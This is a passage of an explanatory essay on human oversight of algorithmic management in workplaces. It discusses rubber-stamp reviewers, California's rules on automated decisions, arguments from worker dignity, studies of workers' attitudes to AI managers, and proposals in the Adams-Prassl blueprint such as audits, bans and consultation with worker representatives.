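Green wrote about governments, but notes that many of the documents also cover private organisations and that much of the analysis applies to them too. But the second step is weaker for some workplace flags. A judge who disagrees with a risk score is trying to predict what a defendant will do, which statistical models often do better. A manager who doubts a time-off-task flag doesn't have to predict anything, and only needs to find out whether the conveyor stopped, which is information the software lacks.

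Green's doubts apply more strongly when the overseer must assess a prediction or pattern, such as a fraud score or a forecast of which workers will fall behind. They also apply to managers who are judged by the same figures as their workers and so have a reason to leave a flag alone.

The claim that oversight requirements give employers cover applies at least as well to companies as to governments. By January 2027, businesses must comply with California's new privacy regulations on automated decisions about matters such as pay, suspension and dismissal. The regulations cover only technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. The Roosevelt Institute's *Significant Decisions* criticises them because employers assess for themselves whether they have enough "human involvement" to be exempt. According to the institute, no authority verifies the assessment and workers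 can't challenge it. An employer could therefore avoid the regulations altogether by appointing a token reviewer. Article 22 of the GDPR creates a similar incentive, but European courts and regulators have at least examined companies' claims of human involvement.

Green's remedy is harder to transfer to companies like Amazon, because warehouse workers can't vote out management the way voters can remove a city council that approves a bad algorithm.

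### Facts, records and dignity

The simplest argument for human overseers is that they can listen to workers. In *Between the Algorithm and a Hard Place*, Enriquez (2023) describes a driver whose app routes them along a street they know is hazardous, and writes that there is often no human manager above the software to appeal to. Engineers might eventually add the hazard to the app, but a person who answers the phone can take it into account the same day. This supports giving workers someone to talk to before a penalty takes effect, but it doesn't justify a reviewer who reads only what the system has recorded.

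A duty to review also gives courts something to test. Because Uber relied on human review, the judges in Amsterdam could ask what its reviewers knew and how they had influenced the decisions. If the law had allowed fully automated account closures, the drivers would have had to show that the software was faulty, probably without seeing how it worked. A reviewer's notes are easier for a judge to assess than a statistical model. But the company writes those notes, so they help only if an outsider can demand them and question the reviewer.

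People may also want a human decision for reasons unrelated to accuracy. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, list correcting errors as one of many roles for a human. Others include justifying a decision, being accountable for it, slowing the process down and protecting the dignity of the people affected.

The argument from dignity is that dismissal is something an employer does to a person who can give reasons against it, not only a prediction about that person's future work. Respect requires that somebody who can understand those reasons consider them. Software can process a worker's reply, but it can't take responsibility for the answer. On this view, the worker has a claim to a human decision even if a manager would make just as many mistakes as the software. Adams-Prassl (2026), in *Regulating AI at Work*, similarly writes that managerial decisions without human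 involvement can alienate workers and violate their dignity, for example in disciplinary cases.

Some evidence suggests that workers value a human manager for more than the outcome. HKUST Business Review's *AI Managers May Be Efficient—But Do Workers Trust Them?* (2025) describes studies with more than 1,500 US employees. Employees strongly preferred a human manager in personal crises or when they felt their sense of agency was threatened, even if an algorithm would take the same actions. A disciplinary meeting could easily be such a situation. However, a preference doesn't establish a moral right, and some people may prefer a human because they hope for a favour.

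Workers' dignity can't justify human review that only rubber-stamps an algorithm's decisions. A clerk who confirms account closures from a list hasn't considered any driver's reasons, and a driver who is told that a person reviewed the case is misled as well as harmed.

Requiring human decisions could also lead to more wrongful dismissals. Suppose, with invented numbers, that software alone would wrongly dismiss 2 out of 100 workers, while managers would wrongly dismiss 5. Three more people would then lose their jobs because of the requirement. A law could avoid this by letting managers cancel dismissals that the software recommends but not add their own. Their mistakes could then only spare workers who should have been dismissed. This rule would suit dismissals for low productivity better than dismissals for dangerous driving, where sparing the wrong person could get someone killed.

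### Workers who prefer automated managers

For *Lessons from Regulating Automated Management*, Enriquez and Anttila (2025) interviewed platform workers in the United States and Finland. Some preferred their automated managers to the people they had worked for before. The Americans described unstable schedules, changing expectations and emotional abuse in earlier low-wage jobs. With an app, they had to guess less about what the boss wanted. The warehouse workers Cheon and Erickson interviewed also found their managers less predictable than the software.

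These workers were comparing whole jobs, and platform work also let them choose their hours, so they may have liked the flexibility more than the automated manager. Some of the human managers they had in mind were also very bad. The Americans who felt more in control had not yet been through a deactivation. Enriquez and Anttila found that platform workers had serious problems when they needed to appeal a decision or get help. A worker can reasonably prefer that an app assign the day's work and still want a person to decide whether to close their account.

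Surveys show more opposition to AI managers than experiments do. In a 2025 poll by Resume Now, a CV-building company, 34% of workers said they would prefer an AI manager and 62% a human one, according to HR Dive. *AI and jobs* (2025), a review of research, describes a study that combined a survey with an experiment on people doing paid online tasks. Survey respondents strongly disapproved of replacing human managers with AI, but the experiment found no significant differences in performance, motivation or sense of fairness between people with human managers and those with AI managers. In *Gender Bias in Perception of Human Managers Extends to AI Managers* (2025), teams of three also had no strong preference initially. Their views of the manager changed after it chose one of them for an award, which suggests that people judge a manager partly by how they fare under it.

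Workers' acceptance of an automated manager is also poor evidence that it treats them fairly. In the Minecraft experiment by Dong and colleagues, workers made a tool in three ten-minute rounds. A manager rated them after each round, and the rating determined their pay.

| Manager | Average pay per round | Effect on workers' sense of fairness, compared with a human manager |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 29 cents | – |
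| Human with AI recommendations | 26 cents | No clear difference |
| AI following rules based on human principles | 18 cents | No clear difference |
| AI trained on people's ratings of gameplay videos | 11 cents | Lower |

Despite the lower pay, workers stayed just as motivated under the rule-based AI. Workers tended to consider it unfair when a human rated them worse than they expected. They reacted less strongly when the rule-based AI did so, perhaps because they saw no disrespect in it. The harsher AI reduced their sense of fairness and their motivation, so workers' tolerance has limits.

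Human managers who received the rule-based AI's recommendations paid nearly as much as those who had no advice. This is some evidence that adding a person can change the outcome in workers' favour, although nobody knew what pay the workers deserved. The managers were other players in a session that lasted about 40 minutes, and a warehouse manager with a target to meet may be less generous.

### People in, after, before and above the loop

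A law can also involve people at other stages. Adams-Prassl (2025), in *Should we ban automated decisions?*, doubts that there should be a general right to a human decision, because a single rule can't suit consumer credit, healthcare and employment alike. Human intervention can even be counterproductive. Adams-Prassl cites Crootof and colleagues' "MABA-MABA trap", named after lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Policymakers fall into it when they see that an algorithm is bad at something and simply add a human to compensate.

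Adams-Prassl favours narrower rules. *Regulating algorithmic management* (Adams-Prassl et al., 2023), an earlier blueprint, sets out many of them and gives people four positions around the "loop" in which software makes decisions.

| Position | When people act | What the blueprint proposes |
|---|---|---|
| In the loop | When the employer decides | Meaningful human involvement in every dismissal |
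| After the loop | When a worker objects | Written reasons, a discussion with a competent person, a review and correction of errors |
| Before the loop | When the employer chooses, sets up or changes the software | Information and consultation for workers' representatives |
| Above the loop | Every year | An assessment of how the software affects working conditions |

The blueprint requires a human in the loop only for dismissals. Dismissal is uniquely harmful, the law already has to identify when it happens, and the exceptions in Article 22 leave doubt about whether an employer may automate it. A broader requirement would also exhaust reviewers and encourage rubber-stamping. Suppose a platform has 100 hours of reviewers' time for 950 suspensions and 50 permanent closures. Reviewing every case allows six minutes for each, while reviewing only the closures allows two hours for each. But the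 950 suspended drivers would have to wait without income for a review after the loop. The Platform Work Directive requires a human decision for suspensions too.

A right to review after the loop also covers less serious decisions. A worker who received a warning because of a performance score could ask how the software had calculated the score, discuss the facts with someone with authority, and have the score recalculated if the data were wrong. Green objects that this leaves people to complain after a decision has already harmed them, and many lack the knowledge or means to do so. Representation is therefore important, as it was in Seattle.

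The 2026 version keeps all four positions and would ban automated dismissal in all circumstances. It would also protect workers in traditional jobs, including warehouse workers, whom the Platform Work Directive leaves out.

The 2023 blueprint notes that some people have proposed making overseers more liable for failures so that they take more care. This could make matters worse. A reviewer who has 96 seconds per case would be liable for mistakes that take 20 minutes to find, which would make the moral crumple zone part of the law. The blueprint also suggests protecting overseers from disproportionate consequences for their mistakes, which seems more sensible. The Institute of Employment Rights' *Algorithmic management and a new generation of rights at work* (2024) would instead extend liability to the companies that develop and market the software.

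### Bans

A ban on a practice can remove the need for an overseer, because the software no longer produces flags to review. The blueprint would ban employers from monitoring workers outside work, in private spaces such as toilets, and in conversations with their representatives. It would also ban software that predicts whether workers will organise. Whole Foods, a supermarket chain owned by Amazon, has given its stores a "risk score" for unionisation. Even careful human review could not make the purpose of such a score acceptable.

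These bans need precise wording and inspectors who can examine the software. A ban on monitoring private spaces, for example, might not cover tracking time off task during a toilet break, because the scanner records only that the worker has stopped scanning.

A ban on automated dismissal is different, because it still relies on a human overseer to make the decision, and that person can rubber-stamp the algorithm's recommendation.

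### Proof before deployment

Green would require an agency to show that oversight works before using an algorithm. Researchers would first test ordinary people with the algorithm, then test the professionals who would use it. If people couldn't oversee it, or it didn't improve their decisions, the agency couldn't use it in that way. The agency would also have to publish its reasons and get approval from the public or an elected body. Green's model for this approval is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments need the council's approval before they use surveillance technology.

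This wouldn't necessarily reduce the human role. For decisions that need a lot of individual judgement, Green would normally leave the decision to people and allow an algorithm only where research showed a benefit. In a warehouse, software could add up the minutes, but a manager would decide whether an excuse was good enough.

An employer would need a couple of hundred planted errors to measure with any precision what share of errors reviewers catch. Few small employers could run such a test, but a software supplier could run it once for many customers. The supplier's results wouldn't show how reviewers perform in a warehouse where managers are afraid to object, so the employer would still have to check performance on the job. A labour inspectorate or a works council could replace the elected body, if the law gave it the power to refuse.

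### Audits of the whole system

Crootof and colleagues recommend regulating the human and the algorithm together as one system. An audit of the whole system could reveal that reviewers rarely overturn a flag because the file omits the worker's explanation, or that most wrong flags come from the same conveyor. The 2026 version of the blueprint would require employers to assess their systems every year, consult workers' representatives and publish the results. Employers would give the full results to representatives and regulators, but could leave trade secrets out of the public version.

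California's regulations show how little an assessment can achieve without those conditions. According to the Roosevelt Institute, employers assess their own systems once every three years, or after a material change, with no independent review. They don't have to consult the workers the software manages, or submit the report unless somebody requests it. They can keep using the system whatever the result.

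Employers would write the blueprint's assessments too, so the value of those assessments would depend largely on whether representatives had the expertise to find what was missing. Audits also need to be enforceable, for example through a power to suspend the software until the employer fixes it.

### Bargaining over design

Worker representatives can prevent some flags, as the works council did at the German logistics company. The blueprint would add algorithmic management to the EU's general rules on informing and consulting workers. Most employers buy their software but usually customise it, which gives representatives a chance to influence which features the employer switches on. Consultation is much weaker than a veto, because an employer can listen to every objection and go ahead anyway. Where national law already gives workers a right of co-determination, the blueprint would extend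 that right to algorithmic management.

In the United States, the Roosevelt Institute wants unions to use California's rules as a starting point. One worker's request for information reveals little, but thousands of requests could show how a system treats the whole workforce and help a union negotiate limits. The institute acknowledges that federal labour law doesn't clearly oblige employers to bargain over algorithmic management. Workers also need a union, and platforms often classify drivers and couriers as independent contractors, who lack employees' legal protections for collective bargaining.
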